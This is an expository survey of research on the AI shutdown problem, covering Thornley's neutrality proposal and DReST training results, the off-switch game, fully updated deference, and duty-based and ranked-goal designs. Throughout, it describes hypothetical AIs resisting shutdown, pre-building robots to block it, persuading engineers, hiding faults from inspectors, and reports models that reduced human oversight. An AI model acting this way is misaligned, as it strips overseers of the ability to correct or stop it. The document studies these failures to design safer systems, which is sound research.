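Thornley proposes giving up completeness. A *trajectory* is a full course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. He would train the AI to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). If a shutdown comes on Friday either way, the AI prefers a sound foundation to a cracked one. But it has no preference between a cracked foundation with a shutdown on Friday and a sound one with a shutdown on Monday, and improving either option would not create a preference.

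Since Thornley defines a lack of preference as random choice, such an AI might seem likely to toss a coin over whether to allow a shutdown. He argues that it would always allow it, in four steps:

1. A competent AI never rules out any shutdown time, whatever it does. If it gave Friday a probability of zero, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would accept a ruinous bet against Friday. Resisting may make Monday much more likely, but both days stay possible. Real choices are therefore between *lotteries* that cover the same lengths, and the AI can have preferences between those.
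2. Someone with no preference between several things won't pay to make one of them more likely. Imagine an ice cream shop that chooses your flavor by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavors, you won't slip the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.
3. The AI has no preference between different lengths, so it won't pay to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*.
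4. Resisting shutdown costs time, energy or computing power that the AI could have spent on its goals. It therefore allows the shutdown.

To get from POST to the first step's preferences over lotteries, the proof requires three more conditions, such as the agent having no circular preferences. Thornley expects competent agents to meet these conditions without special training.

He illustrates the result with an AI that cares only about making paperclips. The table gives the AI's total output for each shutdown time, with the probability of that time in brackets.

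| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximizes expected paperclips resists, since it expects 1.8 if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. A neutral AI compares the options within each column. It makes one fewer paperclip by resisting, whether the shutdown comes early or late, so it allows the shutdown. The example deliberately uses a bad goal, because Thornley wants the AI to be safe to stop even if its developers fail to give it the right goals.

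Comparing columns doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose an AI can earn $1 for its user now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. Earning now is better if the shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*, for such cases. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of option X given a shutdown at length l. The AI chooses X over Y if

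Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y), summed over all possible lengths l.

Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the AI invests. An ordinary expected-utility agent would multiply each term by the probability of that trajectory length. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so the AI gains nothing by changing them. The derivation requires ordinary expected-utility preferences among trajectories of the same length. It also requires indifference between certain lotteries, which determines how much a dollar at one length counts relative to a dollar at another. Developers can choose these relative weights in training to make the AI plan as if an early shutdown were unlikely.

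Thornley compares the result to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. They would still save money and plan ahead, but would see no point in trying to stay alive. The AI doesn't need a false belief to behave this way, and may know that it could block the switch.

### Training an AI to be neutral

To train this disposition, Thornley and his colleagues devised a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. It gives an agent less reward each time the agent repeats a trajectory length it has already chosen. They first tried it in 2024 on simple agents that each learned to move around a single *gridworld*, a small board of squares. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues tested whether DReST also works for neural networks in situations the networks haven't seen before.

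Take a board where the agent normally shuts down after two moves. It can reach a coin worth 2 in that time. It can also step on a button that delays the shutdown by one move, which gives it time to reach a coin worth 4 instead. The agent plays the same board many times in a row without being able to remember its earlier choices. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns the reward

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

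where a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available, here two. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could have collected at the length it chose. Dividing by m means that the best coin at either length counts as 1, so the longer game has no built-in advantage.

Suppose λ = 0.9 and the agent has pressed the button in each of the first ten rounds. In round 11, pressing it again and collecting the coin earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Leaving the button alone and collecting the smaller coin earns 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. The agent does best by varying its choice, but it doesn't know what it did last time, so it can't alternate and has to choose at random.

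Two measures show how well the training works:

Neutrality = −Σ P(L = l) · log₂ P(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ P(L = l) · E[C | L = l] / max E[C | L = l]

Here L is the length the agent ends up with, and C is the value of the coins it collects. Neutrality is highest when the agent chooses every length equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. The table compares three agents on the example board, ignoring a small discount for coins collected later.

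| What the agent does | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average value collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the button and takes the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Presses it half the time and always takes the right coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Presses it 80% of the time but then misses the 4 half the time | 0.72 | 0.6 | 2 |

The 2024 paper includes a proof that any policy that maximizes DReST reward over several rounds has the highest possible neutrality and usefulness, like the agent in the middle row.

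Cullen and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 boards, then tested them on 200 new ones. For comparison, they trained other networks with an ordinary reward for coins.

| | Usefulness on new boards | Neutrality on new boards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0 |
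| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary reward | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DReST | 1 | 0.97 |

The DReST networks were also more useful than the ordinary networks on new boards, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary networks did better on the boards they had trained on, so choosing randomly may have kept the DReST networks from memorizing those boards. The DReST networks became useful about as quickly as the ordinary ones, even though learning from repeated rounds could have been slow.

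The last two rows are for a small language model that read descriptions of boards and chose among five courses of action. After DReST training, it pressed the button and took the larger coin in 436 of 1,000 tests, and took the smaller coin without pressing the button in the other 564. It never chose a plainly worse option, but it took much longer than the ordinary version to reach full usefulness.

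Pressing a button on a board is very different from resisting an operator, so Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 scenarios with a human overseer. One option had a higher expected reward but reduced the human's oversight, while the other preserved oversight and gave a higher reward for any given time of shutdown. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time, and the DReST model did so 47 percent of the time.

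That is a large reduction, but under Neutrality the rate would be 0 percent, since the option that kept the oversight was better at every length. A rate of 47 percent is close to a coin toss. The model seems to have learned to choose at random between long and short games without learning that it shouldn't accept a worse option to change the odds. Refusing that trade is the ice cream step in Thornley's argument, which he expects competent agents to follow by default. A three-billion-parameter model may not be competent enough to test this expectation, and Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to future work.

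### Two parts that must agree

Groups can have preferential gaps even if none of their members do. If one partner prefers the mountains, the other prefers the sea, and they change their plans only when both agree, they will keep whichever holiday they have booked even if the other one comes with a free breakfast.

Wentworth and David Lorell use this idea in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024). They divide the AI into two parts with different goals, and the AI acts only on plans that both parts accept. One part pursues the normal goal and judges every plan as if nobody will press the switch, while the other pursues the suspend goal and judges every plan as if somebody will. As in Olah and Taylor's proposal, each part treats the switch's position as fixed whatever the AI does, so neither sees any gain in moving it.

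The crane software shows how this could work. The table gives each part's score for four plans.

| Plan | Normal part | Suspend part |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Quick software that ignores the switch | 10 | −1,000 |
| Careful software | 9.99 | 0 |
| Careful software, and charm the engineers | 8.99 | 0 |

The suspend part vetoes the quick software. The normal part counts charming the engineers as a waste of a unit, so the AI chooses careful software and leaves the engineers alone. The designer doesn't have to balance the two goals or estimate how likely a press is.

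The veto also creates problems. If the suspend part scored careful software at −0.001 because of a slight risk after a press, it would prefer to do nothing, and the AI would never build a crane. The designer could let the parts bargain, but would then have to say how much each may demand and what happens if they can't agree, since doing nothing is a poor fallback when a beam is in the air. Each part also plans for a world that may never occur, like the AI that prepares to work through gas alarms.

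### Can the gaps be exploited or closed?

The usual objection to preferential gaps is that someone can exploit them. A traveler who has booked a seaside holiday with breakfast may swap it for a mountain one because she has no preference between them. For the same reason, she may then swap the mountain holiday for the seaside one without breakfast. She has now given up breakfast and gained nothing. An AI that lost resources this way might remove the gaps from its preferences to avoid further losses.

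The traveler can protect herself by remembering what she gave up and never accepting anything worse. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal version of this defense, in which an agent with gaps can avoid plans that leave it worse off than another plan it could have followed. But after the first swap, the traveler refuses the sea without breakfast, although she would have accepted it if she had started with the mountains. This side effect, in which past choices make an agent act as if it ranked the options, is called *trammelling*.

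Wentworth worries about a version of trammelling that involves the switch. Suppose that, if the AI does nothing, the week ends in A₁ (a cracked foundation) with probability 0.4, A₂ (a sound one) with probability 0.2, and B (a press of the switch) with probability 0.4. The AI could arrange for the switch to be pressed in half of the cases that would have ended in A₁, and block an equal number of presses in cases where the foundation would turn out sound. A₁ then has probability 0.2, A₂ has 0.4 and B still has 0.4. The overall probability of a press is unchanged, and the foundation is more often sound. But the AI now decides when the switch is pressed, which was supposed to be up to the engineers.

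Thornley replied in the comments that trammelling can give the AI a preference where it had none, but can't reverse a preference it already has. The neutral AI in the paperclip example already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whenever shutdown happens. Gaining preferences between other options wouldn't change that. Wentworth said he was reasonably optimistic too, but that choosing a different decision rule wouldn't automatically solve the problem.

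The reply covers an AI that resists after learning its circumstances, but not one that makes arrangements beforehand. Thornley accepts that neutral agents will sometimes manage the news, like the AI that built an arm to press its switch when a coin landed tails. In his example, an AI earns $2 for certain and may then earn $3 more if it has good luck and keeps running. It can build a robot in advance that will block a shutdown only after good news.

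| | Leave things alone | Build the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes early | $2 (40%) | $2 (10%) |
| Shutdown comes late, after bad news | $2 (50%) | $2 (50%) |
| Shutdown comes late, after good news | $5 (10%) | $5 (40%) |
| Average if the shutdown comes late | $2.50 | $3.33 |

An early shutdown is worth $2 with or without the robot, but a late one is worth more with the robot, because more of the late shutdowns then follow good news. A neutral AI therefore builds the robot if the robot is free. If the robot costs $1, the sum under Neutrality+ is $1 + $2.33 = $3.33 with it and $2 + $2.50 = $4.50 without it, so the AI doesn't build it. The break-even price is about 42 cents.

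Thornley offers several reasons not to worry much about this. The AI has to be able to bind itself in advance, because it no longer wants to resist once the good news arrives. Developers can ensure that such arrangements take a lot of resources. A neutral AI also won't use extra resources to hide what it is doing, since hiding only affects when someone shuts it down. If building the robot in full view takes slightly fewer resources, the AI does so, and the engineers can stop it. This is an advantage over an AI that wants to survive, but only if someone is watching and the method that takes the fewest resources is easy to see.

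A similar problem arises if the AI treats its survival as evidence of its power. In another of Thornley's examples, the AI thinks that if it resists and is still running later, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Resisting then looks better in the case where shutdown comes late. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the AI would choose an attempt so feeble that it hardly changes its chances of survival. His answer seems right if the AI reasons as he expects, but it makes safety depend on what the AI infers from unlikely events.

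### The price in performance

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. More time is often worth having, and a neutral agent gives it no weight. On the example board, the neutral agent collects 3 on average and the ordinary agent collects 4. If the larger coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would collect 201 on average and the ordinary agent 400. Yet both would score 1 on the usefulness measure, which compares an agent only with others that had the same amount of time.

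He compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying keeps you out of jail. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character demands $10 to protect your car. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. He says a neutral AI makes no such mistake, because it has no preference between a longer trajectory and a shorter one. This defends the AI's reasoning, but its operators may well prefer one of those trajectories to the other.

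Outside simple boards, the AI can't choose with certainty how long it runs, and under Neutrality+ it invests, so the loss from random choice should mostly disappear. But neutrality can cause another loss. Thornley describes an AI that can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft. The chance that it then keeps running and earns another $100 is 99 percent after honest work and 1 percent after theft. The expected value is therefore $100 for honest work and $3 for theft. The neutral AI steals, because theft brings in one more dollar whether the shutdown comes early or late.

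Thornley calls this recklessness and accepts it as a drawback. He answers that the AI lets its operators shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike theft and start it again. They then need to get only its neutrality right on the first attempt, and can correct its other goals later. This helps considerably if the first reckless act is a petty theft, but less if the act is hard to undo or notice. The prospect of a shutdown would at least have deterred an ordinary AI.

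Whether the drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how likely a capable AI is to resist shutdown otherwise. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments exaggerate this risk, so he would accept fewer drawbacks to protect against it.

### Does a neutral AI keep its switch working?

Neutrality+ handles the crane software better than Armstrong's correction term did. For each version of the software, the neutral AI adds the value if the shutdown switch is pressed to the value if it isn't. It chooses the careful version, which totals 9.99, against −990 for the other. It gives weight to early shutdowns instead of planning as if none will happen. This works only if the AI's goals count what the crane does after the AI has shut down.

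A neutral AI is less reliable at keeping the switch working. If the lever jams, repairing it costs 5 and makes an earlier shutdown more likely. A neutral AI never gives anything up for that effect, so it leaves the lever jammed. Designers could add a preference for reporting faults that is equally strong however long the AI runs before shutdown. The AI would then report the jam whatever effect the report had on its shutdown.

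A neutral AI may also block the switch by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It would have left the button alone if the button had been elsewhere, but it won't accept a less convenient site to keep the button clear. He recommends several independent switches, so the AI is unlikely to block them all by chance.

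The definition of shutdown also matters. A trash-collecting robot that didn't care about any kind of stoppage might walk into traffic. Thornley therefore suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. Being hit by a car then doesn't change the trajectory's length, so the robot can prefer to avoid it and waits for the road to clear. But under this definition it can also prefer that nobody cuts its power without sending the signal. If the engineers give up on the jammed lever and go to pull the plug, the AI may have a reason to stop them. Designers would need to define the signal broadly enough to cover every way the operators might tell the AI to stop.

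Sub-agents are less of a problem than one might expect, because an AI that wants help can copy itself, and the copies will be neutral too. It would have to train capable helpers that aren't neutral, which is expensive and easier for people to notice. Thornley's argument is weaker if the AI can hire other companies' models, since it could then get helpers that aren't neutral for the price of a subscription.

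## Can the disposition come from the AI's view of its own fallibility or its duties?

A neutral AI leaves its switch alone because it has no preference about when it stops, so it doesn't need to believe that its operators know better. People usually accept correction because they may be wrong or because they have a duty to. A surveyor lets a colleague check her figures in case she has made a mistake, and she follows the building code even when she is sure a shortcut would be safe. Researchers have tried to give an AI both kinds of reason.

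### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI that wants whatever a human wants, but isn't sure what that is. The AI is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait, so the human can allow it or switch the AI off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

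Suppose the building-site AI is considering pouring concrete today. It thinks the pour is worth 10 to the engineers with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Pouring at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the engineers are perfect judges, they allow the pour only when it is worth 10. Waiting for their decision is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the AI waits.

In this game a press carries information. The coffee machine treats being switched off like being struck by lightning, as an event that only gets in the way. If the engineers pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the AI would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the AI never loses by waiting, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. Its gain over the next best option is

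Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) },

where U is the value of the act to the human. In the example this is min{6, 4} = 4, the difference between waiting and acting.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. If it is 99.9 percent sure that the pour is good, acting is worth 9.98 and waiting for an answer is worth 9.99. The AI would then act without asking if the delay wasted time worth even 0.02.

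Human error makes a bigger difference. Suppose the engineers make the wrong choice 30 percent of the time.

| AI's confidence that the pour is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 30% of the time | What the AI does with the fallible judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6 | 2 | −1 | Switches itself off |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 3 | Waits |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 4 | Waits or acts |
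| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 6.5 | Acts |

If the AI's confidence is p and the engineers' error rate is e, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is therefore better only if p is less than 1 − e, so the AI in this example defers only while it trusts the engineers' judgment more than its own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result, and it is clearly right for some machines. A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the operators of an advanced AI need the switch most when the AI wrongly judges them no more competent to use it than a toddler.

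A constant error rate may be too pessimistic, because people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows an act of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. Someone who errs 30 percent of the time when 10 units are at stake would err only about 1.4 percent of the time over 50 units. If the AI's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

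Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows when the AI is unsure and the human responds to the real value of the act. The second term is what the AI would lose if it were overruled at random.

Making the AI very unsure, as the formula suggests, has a drawback, because an AI with no idea what people want can't choose a sensible act to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need to balance uncertainty, since an AI has less reason to let a fallible human stop it if it is too certain, but is too inefficient to be useful if it is too uncertain. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the value of the game, the human did best with an AI whose uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the AI had more acts to choose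 from, so the downside of deference probably grows as AIs take on more complicated work.

The game also gives a confident AI a motive to influence its operators. Suppose the AI is 95 percent confident and can't bypass the engineers, but can persuade them to approve the pour at a loss of 1. It expects 8 from persuading them and 6.5 from letting them decide freely, so it persuades them.

### An AI that is unsure about the wrong things

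The theorem assumes that the AI knows how to interpret what people do. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if it doesn't. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general setting behind the off-switch game, an AI tries to maximize a human's reward and learns about that reward from the human's behavior.

In Carey's example, the AI can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is right. One AI in ten contains a programming error that reverses a sign, so it believes the risky path is worth 2 or 54 and always takes it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which outweighs anything the human could gain in the other cases.

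Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty AI expects a utility of at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so nothing it could learn from the command would make it stop. It is uncertain about what the human wants and eager to learn, but it doesn't consider the possibility that it has this error.

Carey then considers an AI with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told. The human can order it to take the safe path and shut it down if it disobeys, which is worth 1 with a sound AI and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty AI can find a way to avoid receiving the command, it does so. Hard-coding therefore isn't a full solution, but Carey emphasizes that it depends on one small module that programmers can check, whereas the argument from uncertainty depends on all the AI's starting beliefs and its whole account of human reward. People press a shutdown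 switch when their other precautions have failed, so they need an argument that still works in that situation.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes how an AI could stop deferring once it has learned all it can, even without a programming error.

Suppose the AI knows that its client wants a school, a hospital or a library, and considers each equally likely. It starts building a school, and when the engineers rush toward the switch, it concludes that the client wants one of the other two. The right building is worth 100 if the AI builds it and a wrong one is worth nothing, so guessing is worth 50 on average. The engineers know what the client wants but build more slowly, so shutting down and leaving the work to them is worth 70. At this point, the AI prefers to shut down.

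But the AI could also avoid the shutdown, find out which building the client wants, and then build it. If finding out reduces the payoff by 5, this plan is worth 95. That makes it better than deferring, which was itself better than guessing.

The client gets the right building as long as it is among the possibilities the AI considers. But if the client wanted a park, which isn't among them, the AI will study the client, decide that the evidence favors the hospital, and build it over everyone's protests. Arbital's *Corrigibility* gives a worse example, in which an AI that wants to make people happy is unsure whether a certain opiate or a certain stimulant gives more pleasure. If people resist the opiate, the AI learns from their objections and switches to the stimulant, but it still won't let anyone turn it off.

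An advanced AI could also foresee that it will eventually want to run things without interference, which would give it a reason to protect its ability to do so now. Arbital concludes that such an AI would behave from the start much like one with a fixed goal.

The AI defers only because it thinks that people's behavior reflects what they want, so a designer who made it believe that it can't learn what they want by watching them would remove its reason to defer. Including a question that no evidence could answer doesn't help either, because the AI would weight each possible answer by its probability and treat the average as its goal.

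### Russell's replies

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contains an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Russell. Russell co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

Russell points out that "keep running and watch" is itself an act. The AI in the off-switch game would announce this act and let the human decide, unless it was already certain of the answer. He suggests that there is no problem if watching is guaranteed to be harmless, and that otherwise the AI has a reason to ask first.

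This reply works for an AI that has real doubts about whether it should keep watching and trusts its operators' judgment. The AI with three possible buildings has few doubts. It estimates that learning first is worth 95 and shutting down 70, and it may attribute the engineers' objection to impatience. The table for the fallible judge applies here too, so a confident AI doesn't wait.

Russell also thinks the example misrepresents his proposal. An AI could be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero, which they should avoid. Even if the designers excluded the true goal but kept one that was nearly right, people would get at least 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

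Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop asking when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting it, even if it is still uncertain. He also expects that any learning rule people now know how to state would lead to a goal far from what they really value. Someone might one day find a rule that works, and an AI following it would hardly need a shutdown switch. But if the programmers left out a line of that rule, the AI wouldn't let them add it later.

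According to the post, the main disagreement is over whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture of human wants that nothing could correct. Russell's figure of 99.9 percent describes a goal whose *results* are nearly right, but a nearly right description of a goal doesn't guarantee nearly right results. For example, an AI might value everything the engineers value except the groundwater under the neighboring school, and drain it to save a little money. Yudkowsky's claim about every learning rule is also hard to establish, because it rests on the failure of the proposals so far.

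Some researchers reply that a good reasoner never finishes learning. Someone who has seen the sun rise in the east every day would still change her mind if it stopped doing so. That is a good reason to build an AI that never rules anything out completely, but it doesn't help with Carey's faulty AI, which can keep learning indefinitely and still misread everything it learns.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. First, the AI might not value learning. The usual proof that an agent should want information it can get without giving anything up assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and an AI with a different attitude to risk may prefer not to know. Second, the AI may value learning but doubt that it will learn what people prefer. An engineer might press the switch because her manager is watching, or leave it alone because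 she is tired, so the AI would see what she chose but might not learn what she wanted.

An AI that treats a press as evidence can decide that the evidence is weak. This conflicts with tracking. For the switch to track the operators' decisions, a press has to settle whether the AI shuts down, even if the AI learns nothing from it.

### Reasoning like a flawed machine

Ordinary uncertainty is about which of several answers is correct. An engineer who wants to shut down an AI may instead worry that the way it reaches its answers is flawed. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* poses the problem of how to build an AI that shares this worry about itself.

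The AI that Arbital describes would see itself as its programmers do, as incomplete and possibly faulty, and would regard their attempts to fix it as good. Suppose it calculates that moving the foundation ten meters would save a third of the budget. An AI with ordinary uncertainty might be 98 percent sure and start digging. Arbital's AI would recognize that a faulty machine would produce this kind of surprisingly large benefit, so it would ask the engineers first. If they then wanted to change how it weighed costs, it would let them make the change rather than predict it and install it itself, because its prediction could contain the same fault.

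Simple attempts to specify this disposition go wrong. If the AI's goal depends on what its programmers want, a sufficiently advanced AI might take the programmers apart to find out. A commenter on the Arbital page asks whether the AI would refrain if it thought most outcomes were terrible, though this might limit it to very small actions. It would also take larger actions once it was confident it had learned which outcomes were safe, which brings back the problem of full updating.

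The basic difficulty is that an AI can take any evidence of its own flaws into account and will then trust its revised conclusion. The designer wants it to finish revising and still believe that its conclusion is worse than what the humans would do. Arbital compares this to *Death in Damascus*, a puzzle from decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that he will find you whether you stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, so whichever city you choose turns out to be the wrong one. A corrigible AI would have to regard every conclusion it reached about its goal in this way, except the conclusion that it should shut down. According to Arbital, it is unclear whether any decision theory can produce such reasoning in a usable form.

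The idea is promising because it may have a simple core. Human values are complicated, but "let the people who built you find and fix your mistakes" might mean the same thing to an alien building an AI, or to an AI building another AI. Arbital suggests that an AI could learn the idea by imagining that it was building a second AI while prone to errors, and asking how it would want the second one to behave. But testing would be difficult, because an AI might behave well while it is weaker than people and reconsider the principle when it is stronger. Arbital therefore recommends the principle as a backup to specific safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button.

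### Training deference directly

Christiano is more hopeful that training could produce this attitude. An AI that wants to help its operators should realize that they want to stay in control and to hear about its mistakes, so it will protect the switch and report its faults without having either as a separate goal. He thinks corrigibility could be a stable attractor because an AI that is slightly less corrigible than its operators intended should help them find and fix the shortfall.

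The argument depends on which faults the AI has. Suppose training leaves it with 20 faults, and at each inspection it helps the engineers find and fix nine-tenths of those that remain. After two inspections, it is likely to have none. But suppose one of the faults is that it wants the engineers to *think* it is helpful. It then has a reason to hide that fault, and perhaps others, at every inspection.

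Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, largely agrees with Christiano but proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal rather than relying on it to emerge from other goals. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Harms, explains that the AI would have no moral values and no separate goal of being harmless. Developers would reward it for behavior such as being willing to shut itself down or surrender power. Harms thinks current training does the reverse by rewarding models for persisting and acquiring resources while trying to align them with human goals.

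He hopes to avoid what happened in the jammed-switch example, where the AI left the switch jammed because it cared more about finishing the foundation. An AI with no interest in the foundation itself would have no reason to avoid repairing the switch or reporting the jam. It would still build the foundation, because doing what its operators ask is part of serving them.

Harms wants this AI to actively help the people it serves choose freely whether to shut it down or change it, and he regards the more passive AI that Yudkowsky prefers as a dead end. Active help makes tracking more secure, because the AI has a reason to keep the switch working and the engineers informed, but it puts non-influence at greater risk. An AI whose only goal is to be correctable might interrupt the engineers every hour to offer them a chance to correct it, or argue with them if they decided to inspect it less often.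 Harms would reply that pestering people is different from respecting their choices, but then training has to teach the AI that difference precisely.

An AI without values of its own also depends heavily on the people who control it. If they ask for something terrible, it has no separate reason to object, so its designers would have to rely on laws, other people and careful limits on who may give it orders.

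Harms and Thornley have debated whether this is better than neutrality. Harms imagines a neutral AI that can build a neutral helper in 99,000 keystrokes or an ordinary goal-directed one in 55,000. The AI builds the ordinary one to save effort, and that helper may then resist shutdown. Thornley answers, as he does about the blocking robot, that a neutral AI wouldn't give anything up to hide what it had built. He also suggests combining the two ideas in an AI that is neutral about how long it runs and, for any given length, has Harms's kind of corrigibility as its goal. If training failed to produce one, the other might still work. Thornley worries that Harms's goal is complicated and so may be harder to train reliably.

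### A duty not to interfere

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes giving an AI duties that no amount of benefit can outweigh, much as a person may keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good. The AI would have one duty not to interfere with a press of the switch and another to comply with it, though it could still prefer to keep running.

This removes the balancing problem in utility indifference, because the duties stay the same when the new contract raises the value of the work from 10 to 30, or to 30 million. The AI also doesn't have to act as if it believed something false, such as that nobody will ever press the switch. Barrington warns against giving a capable AI false beliefs, because it will draw further conclusions from them and may act on those.

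Barrington models the duties with a *lexicographic* ranking. The AI compares acts by how well they fulfill its duties and considers their other benefits only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

A strict ranking has trouble with small risks. Suppose digging a trench might cut the switch's cable. If the duty forbids only acts that are certain to damage the switch, the AI may dig even when the chance of cutting the cable is 90 percent. But the AI can do almost nothing if the duty forbids any risk of damage. Barrington's solution is to round each act's expected weight, for example to the nearest whole number. If disabling the switch has a weight of −100, a trench with a 0.1 percent chance of cutting the cable has an expected weight of −0.1, which rounds to 0, so the AI may dig. With a 3 percent chance, the expected weight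 is −3, and the AI has to find another route if it can.

Rounding the expected weight works better than ignoring all small probabilities, because it takes account of how bad the violation would be. A 0.1 percent chance of disabling the switches at 50 sites has an expected weight of −5, so it still counts. Rounding also limits how much effort the AI will put into checking its switch. If the chance of a fault is 1 in 10,000, the expected weight is −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the AI can go back to work.

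But small risks add up. If each trench has a 0.4 percent chance of cutting the cable, the AI may dig every one, and after 200 trenches the chance that it has cut the cable is about 55 percent. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the AI takes more risks, which in effect limits the total risk it can take.

Another of his examples shows that such an agent may do something when uncertain that it wouldn't do if it knew the facts, whatever they were. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will lead to many deaths. If an empty chamber is next, firing will only give her a small fright. If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was next, his duty would forbid him to fire. If he knew that an empty one was next, he would have no reason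 to fire. But if he doesn't know, the 1 percent risk of killing her may round to zero, and the chance of saving many people then favors firing.

Ronnie therefore has a reason not to look. An AI with a duty toward its switch could have the same reason not to check the ground for cables, since finding one would oblige it to stop digging. This is Neth's first worry, an agent that doesn't value learning. Designers could add a duty to check, but they would then have to specify how thoroughly the AI must check.

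Loopholes are a more general problem, as Barrington acknowledges. The AI still prefers to keep running, so it has a motive to look for ways around its duties. A duty not to interfere with the switch might not cover charming the engineers or building a helper that has no duties. Soares and colleagues raised the same objection to penalties, although a duty, unlike a penalty, can't be outweighed by a large enough gain.

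Conitzer found similar loopholes when he reversed the ranking and put shutdown first. An AI whose top goal is to press its shutdown button might find a way to press it without shutting down. An AI whose top goal is to be shut down might achieve that by blowing up the world. He suggests making the goal to press the button *and thereby* shut down. He also notes that a language model might not follow the ranking. If its earlier training taught it to complete every objective, it might finish the lower-ranked task before shutting down.

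### Five ranked goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers a more detailed ranking. It first proves that no single reward can satisfy the five requirements of 2015 in every environment where the AI can shut itself off, tamper with its reward, or earn reward from outcomes that people consider catastrophic. It then gives the AI five separate goals, from most to least important:

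1. Wait for a human's decision before acting.
2. Keep the switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The AI multiplies its scores on the five goals by weights α₁ to α₅ and adds up the results. The weights have to be far enough apart that a safety goal outweighs the goals below it whenever they conflict. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 200, 150, 100, 60 and 1. Telling a lie changes the third score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 200. The most the AI could gain on the two lower goals is 60 + 20 = 80, so it doesn't lie.

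The paper proves that, in a single round of the off-switch game, an AI with suitable weights always waits for the human, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. Human error doesn't change this, because the AI scores points for waiting whether or not the human judges well. At 95 percent confidence, this AI still asks, while the AI in the original game acted without asking.

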